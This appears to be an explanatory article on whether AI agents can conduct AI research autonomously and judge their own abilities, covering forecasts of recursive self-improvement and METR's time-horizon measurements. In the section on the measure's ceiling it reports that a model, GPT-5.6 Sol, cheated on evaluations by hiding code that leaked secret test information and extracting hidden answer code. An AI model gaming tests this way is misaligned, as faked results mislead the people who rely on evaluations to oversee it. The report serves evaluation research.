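# Whether Current AI Systems Can Do AI Research on Their Own and Judge Their Own Abilities

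## What counts as autonomous AI research and as knowing one's own abilities

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems by proposing ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. Programs have tuned parts of machine-learning models for more than a decade, but only within search spaces and against scores that people had set, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) recount in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field. Large language models have since taken on much broader work, from picking an idea to drafting the paper about it. How much of this work a system can do unsupervised depends partly on how well it can judge its own abilities, because a system working alone has to catch its own mistakes.

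### From language model to research agent

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until it predicts well across an enormous body of text and code. They then make it useful through post-training. They may train it further on a smaller set of worked examples, which is a form of fine-tuning, and they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Reinforcement learning works best where scores are easy to compute, as with code that either passes its tests or fails them, and nobody has an equally easy way to score whether a research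 question is well chosen.

A language model by itself only returns text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model writes the next command. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure is called the scaffold. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so any result depends on both. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for mathematics and machine learning whose longest session ran for over 20 hours without human intervention, sending experiments to several machines.

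A system can run for a long time without working autonomously, and definitions of autonomy vary widely. Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it, rather than a human, picks the next action within at least one stage of research, so an agent that only generates ideas would qualify. The stricter definition requires the system to complete every stage with no human choosing, correcting or checking along the way.

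### One project through the research loop

In an ordinary research project, a team might want to know whether a small language model learns arithmetic word problems better when its fine-tuning examples go from easy to hard than when they are in random order.

Someone first has to choose this question over many others, which requires knowing what other people have tried and guessing whether a gain in a small model would carry over to a large one. They then have to design the experiment by deciding which model and examples to use, how to rank the examples by difficulty, which test problems to hold back, and how much computing time to use. A sound design also includes training a second copy of the model on the same examples in shuffled order for the same number of steps, so that only the order differs. Running the experiment means writing the training code, launching it, watching it and restarting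 whatever crashes.

Suppose the model with ordered examples then solves 46% of 500 test problems and the other model 43%. The standard error on the difference is about three points, so the gap could easily be chance. It could also come from a bug, such as test problems in the training set. Someone has to work out which explanation is right, then start the loop again by deciding whether to repeat the runs with new random seeds, try a larger model, write the result up or drop the idea.

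Who makes these choices depends on how the team uses the agent. Zimmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of AI involvement. The top two, "collaborator" and "research associate", involve agents. At these two levels, the team and the agent would divide the work on the project above roughly as follows, with autonomous research in the strict sense added for comparison.

| Stage | AI as collaborator | AI as research associate | Autonomous research |
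|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Person | Person | Agent |
| Design the experiment | Person | Agent, within the person's plan and metrics | Agent |
| Run it | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Read the result | Person | Agent, with periodic human audits | Agent |
| Decide what comes next | Person | Agent, until the person redirects it | Agent |

Levels of this kind record how much humans intervene. They do not measure intelligence or scientific merit, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says of its own six-level scale. A very capable system may work under close supervision for safety or legal reasons, and a team can let a weak agent run unattended and get worthless results.

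A closed loop requires more than repetition. An agent that trains the small model with fifty different learning rates and keeps the best has repeated one step fifty times. *EvoMaster* (2026), which presents a framework for scientific agents, requires feedback from outside the model's own reflection, a record that outlasts the run, a later hypothesis or experiment that changes because of it, and explicit evidence for each decision to continue, go back or stop. In the example, the agent would have to see that the three-point gap is within noise and plan different runs for that reason.

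The example is also much smaller than the work at a leading AI company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, breaks that work into six categories and more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The tasks include keeping large computing clusters running and deciding whether to scale up a training method. Each is rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. A large company also has to authorise expensive or irreversible steps, such as a big training run or the release of a model. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) treat authorising such steps and setting research direction as the two parts of decision-making, and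 find that AI companies have handed over less of the decision-making to AI than of the execution or review.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

In public discussion, people tend to conflate four claims about AI in AI research: that AI writes the code, that it speeds up human researchers, that it completes the whole research loop alone, and that it builds a successor that is better at building successors.

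The statement about code has the strongest support. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credited Claude with more than 90% of the code it merges as of November 2026. In the fine-tuning project, this would cover most of the typing in one of the five stages, and a person could have made every choice in the other four.

It also leaves open how much faster the researchers work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports eight times as much merged code per engineer per day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Part of the reason is that coding is only one part of a project. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the other 60% remains, so the project finishes about 1.7 times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering.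 Anthropic reports experiencing it when human review became a bottleneck as more code moved through the company.

Evidence that AI speeds up researchers does not show that it can complete the research loop without them. An Anthropic project from April 2026 came close to autonomous research. Agents received an open problem in AI safety, proposed hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment. But humans had chosen the problem, which is the first step of the loop, and written the rubric for judging the results. OpenAI draws a similar line. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, by OpenAI's own metrics, the company has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its goal for March 2028 is a system that sets its own research questions. Anthropic uses the Epoch AI scale, and none of the areas of AI research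 measured there had reached the fully autonomous level by August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

The last of the four statements describes recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky later specified that the system's capacity to improve has to grow, not just its performance on tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" loosely, to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, which doesn't require any single program to rewrite its own code.

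*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion that is checkable in principle. A system produces recursive gain when it helps make a successor that can reach a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. Say a model needs 1,000 experiments to find a change in training that adds three points on some test. If its successor finds three more points in 800 experiments, and the next system in 640, the process meets the criterion so far. If the successor instead needs 1,500 because the easy ideas have run out, each model is still better than the last, but the gain is not recursive. Even then, progress could speed up in calendar time if enough agents worked in parallel. This is why Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*,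 that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement.

Sources disagree about whether recursive self-improvement can involve humans. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a property of a whole research organisation, including its people. It puts the threshold where a small gain in AI research ability adds enough productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. Below that point, AI assistance produces ordinary acceleration. Companies' safety policies add their own formal thresholds. The wider definition is more informative for forecasting because a feedback process could take off while people still approve each step. Under it, an agent could also complete the research loop alone without improving recursively. For example,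 it might run fine-tuning studies unaided for years without ever producing a better researcher.

### Before, during and after a task

Self-assessment is a system's estimate of whether it can do a task or has done it correctly. An agent assesses itself well if its estimates match what happens. This does not require inner awareness, just as a weather service can be right about its own error rate without it.

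Before starting the fine-tuning comparison, an agent might estimate that it has a 70% chance of finishing within ten hours of computing time. Its estimates are well calibrated if it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%, and the same holds at other levels. Choosing which tasks to hand over also requires discrimination, which means the agent gives higher probabilities to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. An agent that succeeds at 70% of all tasks and always answers "70%" is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for choosing between tasks.

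An agent has to update its estimate as evidence comes in during the work. If the error on the training examples stops falling after an hour, for example, the method may be weak, or the code may have frozen the wrong part of the network. An agent that cannot tell which will keep spending money. Zimmer and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, which may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the research plan lacks detail.

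Judging the finished result is a separate skill. Once the code has run and the results table shows the ordered model ahead by three points, the agent must say whether the claim holds. Ding and colleagues are mainly concerned with the difference between completing a task and producing a claim that somebody can verify. They point out that self-critique, a common feature of research agents, is not by itself an independent check. Being good at one kind of assessment also does not guarantee being good at another. A model could predict well beforehand whether it will succeed, because it has learned that long tasks usually fail, yet be unable to say which of its finished analyses contains an error.

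### Why working alone depends on noticing errors

A project of any size is a chain of steps, and one unnoticed mistake can spoil the result. If each step goes right with probability *p*, and errors strike independently, all *n* steps go right with probability *p* to the power *n*. For twenty steps at 97% that is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Now let the agent catch and repair half of its errors. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 3% to 1.5%, and 0.985²⁰ is about 74%. The effect grows with the length of the chain:

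| Steps, each 97% reliable | No errors caught | Half caught and repaired | Nine in ten caught and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 74% | 94% |
| 50 | 22% | 47% | 86% |
| 100 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

The two agents are equally good at individual steps. Over a hundred steps, though, the one without checks almost never finishes with no errors left, while the one that catches nine errors in ten does so about three-quarters of the time. People do much of the checking in supervised work, but an agent working alone has to do all the checking itself.

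The assumption that errors are independent can mislead in either direction. If mistakes cluster in a few hard projects, more of the remaining projects will be free of errors than the table suggests. But an agent may also miss an error in review for the same reason it made it. For example, an agent that misunderstands how to separate training data from test data will probably approve its own faulty split. If one error in three is undetectable to the agent in this way, then even if it catches all the others, one step in a hundred still goes wrong, and a twenty-step project succeeds at most 82% of the time. More rounds of self-review would not raise that limit, but a different checker might, whether a person, a test suite or a model with different blind spots.

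The table also leaves out false alarms and failed repairs. False alarms waste time and can lead an agent to "repair" something that was correct. Real figures would be somewhat worse for both reasons.

Self-assessment at the end of a project is useful even if the agent can't fix the flaws it finds. Of a hundred twenty-step projects done without any checking, about 54 are sound. If the agent could withhold half of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones, 54 of the remaining 77 reports would be right, or about 70%. Self-assessment could also help the agent decide when to ask for help. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes a research system with adjustable human involvement, argues that human expertise is most useful at a few decision points, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment, and that requiring approval of every step would cancel the savings from automation.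 In that system, the decision points are fixed in advance. An agent that could tell which parts of its work were unreliable could choose them itself.

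## Three views of what current systems can do

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, and the forecasting group AI Futures Project expect AI to do AI research without people within about a year or two. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors have found that today's agents can handle the engineering but lack the judgement that research requires. A third view is that AI does make research faster, but that this speed-up won't necessarily compound. The second and third views are compatible, and people on all sides accept that agents already do much of the engineering.

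Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that much depends on how broadly one believes current systems can think, and on whether there is a limit to what they can do without human help and imagination.

### Autonomous research within a year or two

Clark made his case in May 2026 in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. His first premise is that AI advances mostly through methodical work. Researchers take a system that performs well, scale up some part of it, fix what breaks and scale up again. They rarely come up with ideas that change the whole field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

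His second premise is that AI can already do most of this work. Agents write and test code, reproduce published results, fine-tune small models and speed up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Many research tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person a few hours, and agents can now do tasks of that length. An agent can also split a larger project among other agents and direct their work.

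Clark concluded that even fairly uncreative systems could keep improving AI on their own, though more slowly than systems with original ideas. In May, he did not think AI could invent radically new ideas, and he left open how much of research, as opposed to engineering, it could automate. He still put the odds at 60% or more that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He thought a demonstration with a smaller model could come sooner, because the most advanced models cost far more and take many people's hard work.

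Clark's premises are stronger than his inference from them. He quotes Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. If AI takes over the perspiration, research speeds up enormously, but a person still has to supply the inspiration. Clark bets that projects can go ahead without that person, because so much past progress came from refining existing knowledge.

He also concedes that every benchmark he cites has flaws, and relies on the trend across all of them. Combining many tests helps when their flaws differ, but not when they share one, such as the automatic scoring used by nearly all the tests of research skill in his essay.

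Choosing a question or recognising a dead end has no such score, and Anthropic acknowledged in June that Claude still has large gaps in these skills. It suggests that models may acquire research taste, the usual name for this judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked. Models used to fail, for example, at explaining why a joke is funny and at solving linguistic riddles. These examples give the idea some support, but models had a great deal of text about jokes and riddles to learn from, whereas feedback on a research direction can take months and a lot of computing time. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether current training methods and network designs can produce research taste.

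In October, Clark moved his expected date for recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. He cited creative-looking work in mathematics and a result from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). In the test, a model is given a fixed research problem and proposes experiments. A separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results and decides what to try next. Sherburn compares how much experimental computing the model and a human expert need to reach the same score. The best model needed less than half as much as the expert baseline, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

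TasteVal supports only part of that inference. The models did not have to choose a problem, and Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes that the tasks produce quick results that are easy to check. The faster trend appears only in computing efficiency, while final performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its view mainly on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report of 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies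 deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

They accept METR's estimate as about right. They also argue that speeding up overall AI progress by some factor is a much bigger change than making staff more productive by the same factor, because progress also depends on things like computing time for experiments, which does not grow when staff work faster. Finally, they assume that research ability will keep rising at least as fast as it has recently. If research taste continues on its recent trend, with no further speed-up from automation, the forecast is still 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating from people's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028.

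These methods give fairly similar dates, but they are not independent. They use overlapping evidence about recent progress, much of it from Anthropic, so one error could shift several of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in around a year. That model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in capabilities, which is one of the main points in dispute.

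The group acknowledges that its earlier model failed. Even the model's most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%, and the group has not settled on an explanation. The failure is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to be cautious about the new one, which partly relies on the same model.

Other people who take short timelines seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default.

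Many people who expect rapid progress also want to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written a second essay under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier* that sets out what AI legislation should include.

### Engineering without research judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that the hard parts of research are choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. An agent can raise a score by trying many changes and keeping the ones that help, but it cannot use that method for these tasks.

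Tasks with an automatic score therefore leave out much of what makes research hard. In the fine-tuning example, if an agent only has to raise the small model's accuracy, someone else has already decided that accuracy on those problems is worth measuring, and the agent doesn't have to work out whether the result applies to larger models.

Some developers have tried to get around this by having AI systems write whole papers and submitting them to conferences. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence too, because peer review is so inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

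Developers can also submit many papers and report only those accepted. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. That acceptance would be weak evidence of how often the system produces good research.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this early evidence and limit their claim to current agents and to open-ended questions that take weeks to answer.

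Others think the problem lies in the type of system. In Zittrain's account, they see language models as essentially pattern-matchers, poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that improvement requires. He notes in response that better AI might need only existing designs with faster computing and more memory. He also describes an opposing camp, who think current systems have absorbed enough human ideas to prototype and test designs quite unlike their own.

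If the gap in judgement is temporary, newer agents should get better at open-ended questions. If it comes from the type of system, scores on well-defined tasks could keep rising while agents make little progress on open-ended questions. Anthropic says a lasting gap is possible, and that closing it might take a new idea as significant as the transformer. It considers a lasting gap unlikely because every ability it can measure has followed the same upward curve. That only partly answers the critics, who argue that the most important abilities are hard to measure.

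*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence about models' judgement in choosing projects. It had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The paper estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

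The benchmark shows which proposals researchers preferred, but nobody knows which would have worked, so a model could lose points for choosing a proposal that would have. Still, together with TasteVal, it suggests that models may be better at choosing the next experiment than at choosing the project. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different fields and use different human baselines.

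### Faster research without a runaway loop

Someone could accept all the evidence of a speed-up and still doubt that it will sustain itself. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. This feedback between generations has not led to a runaway process so far. Thickstun adds that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

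The dispute is about whether the feedback will get stronger. Suppose people alone would need 12 months to build the next model, and AI help cuts this to six. The new model is better at research, so with its help the work goes 2.5 times as fast as it would with people alone. If the easy improvements have run out and the model after that would take people alone 18 months, it takes 7.2 months with AI help, so progress slows down even though the AI is better. If it would take people alone only 13 months, it takes 5.2 months with AI help, and progress speeds up.

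*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* puts its threshold between cases like these two. We cannot determine which case we are in from today's speed-up alone, however accurately we measure it, because the answer also depends on how much the next model will add and how much harder the work will become.

According to thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length, Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

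Anthropic expects the gains to compound even if Claude never develops good research taste, because each person could direct far more work. By Amdahl's law, research can become at most 20 times as fast if people still have to do 5% of the work at their old speed. That would still mean two decades of progress in a year, so the gains could change the world before they level off. Physical limits might apply much earlier, and Anthropic's list of them includes chip production, the growth of power grids and the speed of connections between chips.

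Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told CityNews that progress gets faster as AI does more of the research, because AI works much more quickly than people. He also thinks companies are now much closer to the larger leaps that earlier experiments failed to produce. But working speed matters less if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, because a faster agent would have to wait too.

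### What the disagreement turns on

Clark's argument depends heavily on whether success on scored tasks carries over to open-ended ones. A single comparison can show that agents are much worse at open-ended research, but not whether the gap is closing. Researchers would need to test several generations of models on both kinds of task to find that out. If agents get better at open-ended questions as their scores rise, the scores help predict future ability, even while the agents' papers fall short. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run their test on more papers with newer models.

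Another key question is whether agents can notice their own failures and act on them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Better error detection alone would not have saved those projects. An agent also needs to know when to abandon an approach. Otherwise, giving it more time may only lead it to extend the same mistake.

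It also matters whether improved systems are better at making further improvements, as the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* requires. Rising capabilities alone do not show this, because companies also keep adding computing power. People who expect a self-sustaining loop should be able to point to gains that persist or grow after accounting for such inputs.

The fourth crux is whether the measured acceleration is real and due to AI. METR would not be surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is central to the AI Futures Project's forecast. Clark's revised forecast, the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and Thickstun's remarks all predate METR's report. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so even if it is accurate, agents could be improving much more slowly at open-ended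 research.

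## How long AI agents can work without help

Many forecasts of autonomous research rely on a graph from METR that shows AI agents completing increasingly long software tasks. The graph plots each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

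### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and is scored automatically. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

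METR then runs the model six times on every task, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of the length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. In its simplest form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

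Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success are four to one at 27 minutes and even at 289 minutes, so making a task 10.7 times as long divides the odds by four, which gives *b* = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585. A 16-hour task is 3.3 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the odds fall to about one to two, a 33% chance of success. Only the two horizons are METR figures. The other values below come from the same calculation and illustrate the curve.

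| Task length for a person | Chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

If Opus 4.5 had run the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, it would have had a 94% chance of completing the 27-minute task and a 10% chance of completing the 16-hour one. Its actual success rate was lower on short tasks and higher on long ones, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model.

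The curve is also unreliable far from the data. Extending it to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite, and the first four rows below come from that work. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Wikipedia's article *METR*, and its confidence interval comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

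| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

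In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

The January figures predate METR's (2026) March correction of a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If horizons double every three months, a 20% cut equals about one month of progress, so the error hardly affects the overall trend.

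The choice of starting date matters much more. METR's January estimates put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The choice of tasks matters too. On the original suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. The same GPT-5 model had a horizon of 138 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on the new one.

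*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimates that AI agents' time horizons are doubling every three and a half months and expects this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which has grown rapidly from a small base. Companies can no longer scale it up so quickly once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

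The same proportional increase in time horizon on METR's graph may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

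This could explain some, but not all, of the fast growth since 2024, when leading models were crossing the easy range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had passed four hours by November, even after the largest possible correction. That is a doubling roughly every four months, though this estimate rests on only two models.

It is harder to tell whether growth sped up again in 2026. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it, or slightly below, at 80%. He used another index to estimate that Mythos Preview would reach about six hours at 80%, which would mean six months of progress in two months. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that its measured 80% horizon was about four hours. That was less than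 Todd estimated but more than three times Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes. Mythos Preview may have had an unusually large training run, so it is weak evidence of a new trend on its own.

### Why the measure reached its ceiling

METR can only estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time if its test suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. The other 26 times are estimates. Todd puts the longest task at about 30 hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build longer ones.

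The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times its lower end, a difference of 3.7 doublings. That is about 11 months of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates, so the measurement can't distinguish a model well ahead of the trend from one that has fallen behind it. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its horizon depends on what METR does with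 such runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs with faked results leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures is the most defensible choice for judging whether a company could leave the agent alone with a task, because a company would not want a faked result. But it may understate what Sol could have done without faking results.

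METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR has since tested models in other ways. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning. These tasks can test research skills more directly, but five are far too few to fit a reliable curve of success rate against task length. Anthropic had the opportunity to review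 and edit the summary of the evaluation.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's next update on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Longer tasks should raise the limit on what the tests can measure, but they cannot by themselves show how well the results apply to research.

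### From long tasks to research

METR's tasks are much tidier than most research. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin bases his criticism partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks are scored automatically, which limits how open-ended they can be. The agent doesn't have to work with or against anyone else, few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and very few penalise mistakes.

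METR's own findings support part of this criticism. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and they performed substantially worse when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score.

The human times also depend on how well people know the project. METR times people who don't know it beforehand, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster. Naam cites estimates of up to ten times faster, in which case a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about an hour and a half of an experienced researcher's work.

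A 50% success rate is also far below what unattended work requires. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, makes this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noting that METR's task suite still has plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success and more at 95%. Since errors compound over a project, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each task would complete four in a row only about 6% of the time. With an 80% chance on each, it would do so about 41% of the time.

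Failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some tasks. For unattended work, a model that can predict which group a task falls into could be more useful than one with a longer time horizon that can't.

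METR responds to criticism that its tasks are too narrow by noting that time horizons have also risen exponentially in other domains. The horizons differ greatly between domains, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds similar growth on a separate machine-learning benchmark, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. Language models predicted how long that benchmark's tasks would take humans, so the growth rate is more informative than the horizon lengths.

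These results make it unlikely that the growth is limited to METR's suite. They don't show that research judgement is growing at the same rate. If it were, even a large gap would close quickly. Naam calculates that at 80% success, agents manage real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that benchmarks imply horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents there completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Closing a 41-fold gap would take 5.4 doublings, or less than two years at one doubling every four months.

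Naam replies that real work isn't keeping pace. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. The comparison covers only a few months and compares real tasks with a horizon inferred from a general capability index. He also had to adjust OpenAI's figures for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Still, whether real work keeps pace is the most important assumption in extrapolating to research, and this early result is evidence against it.

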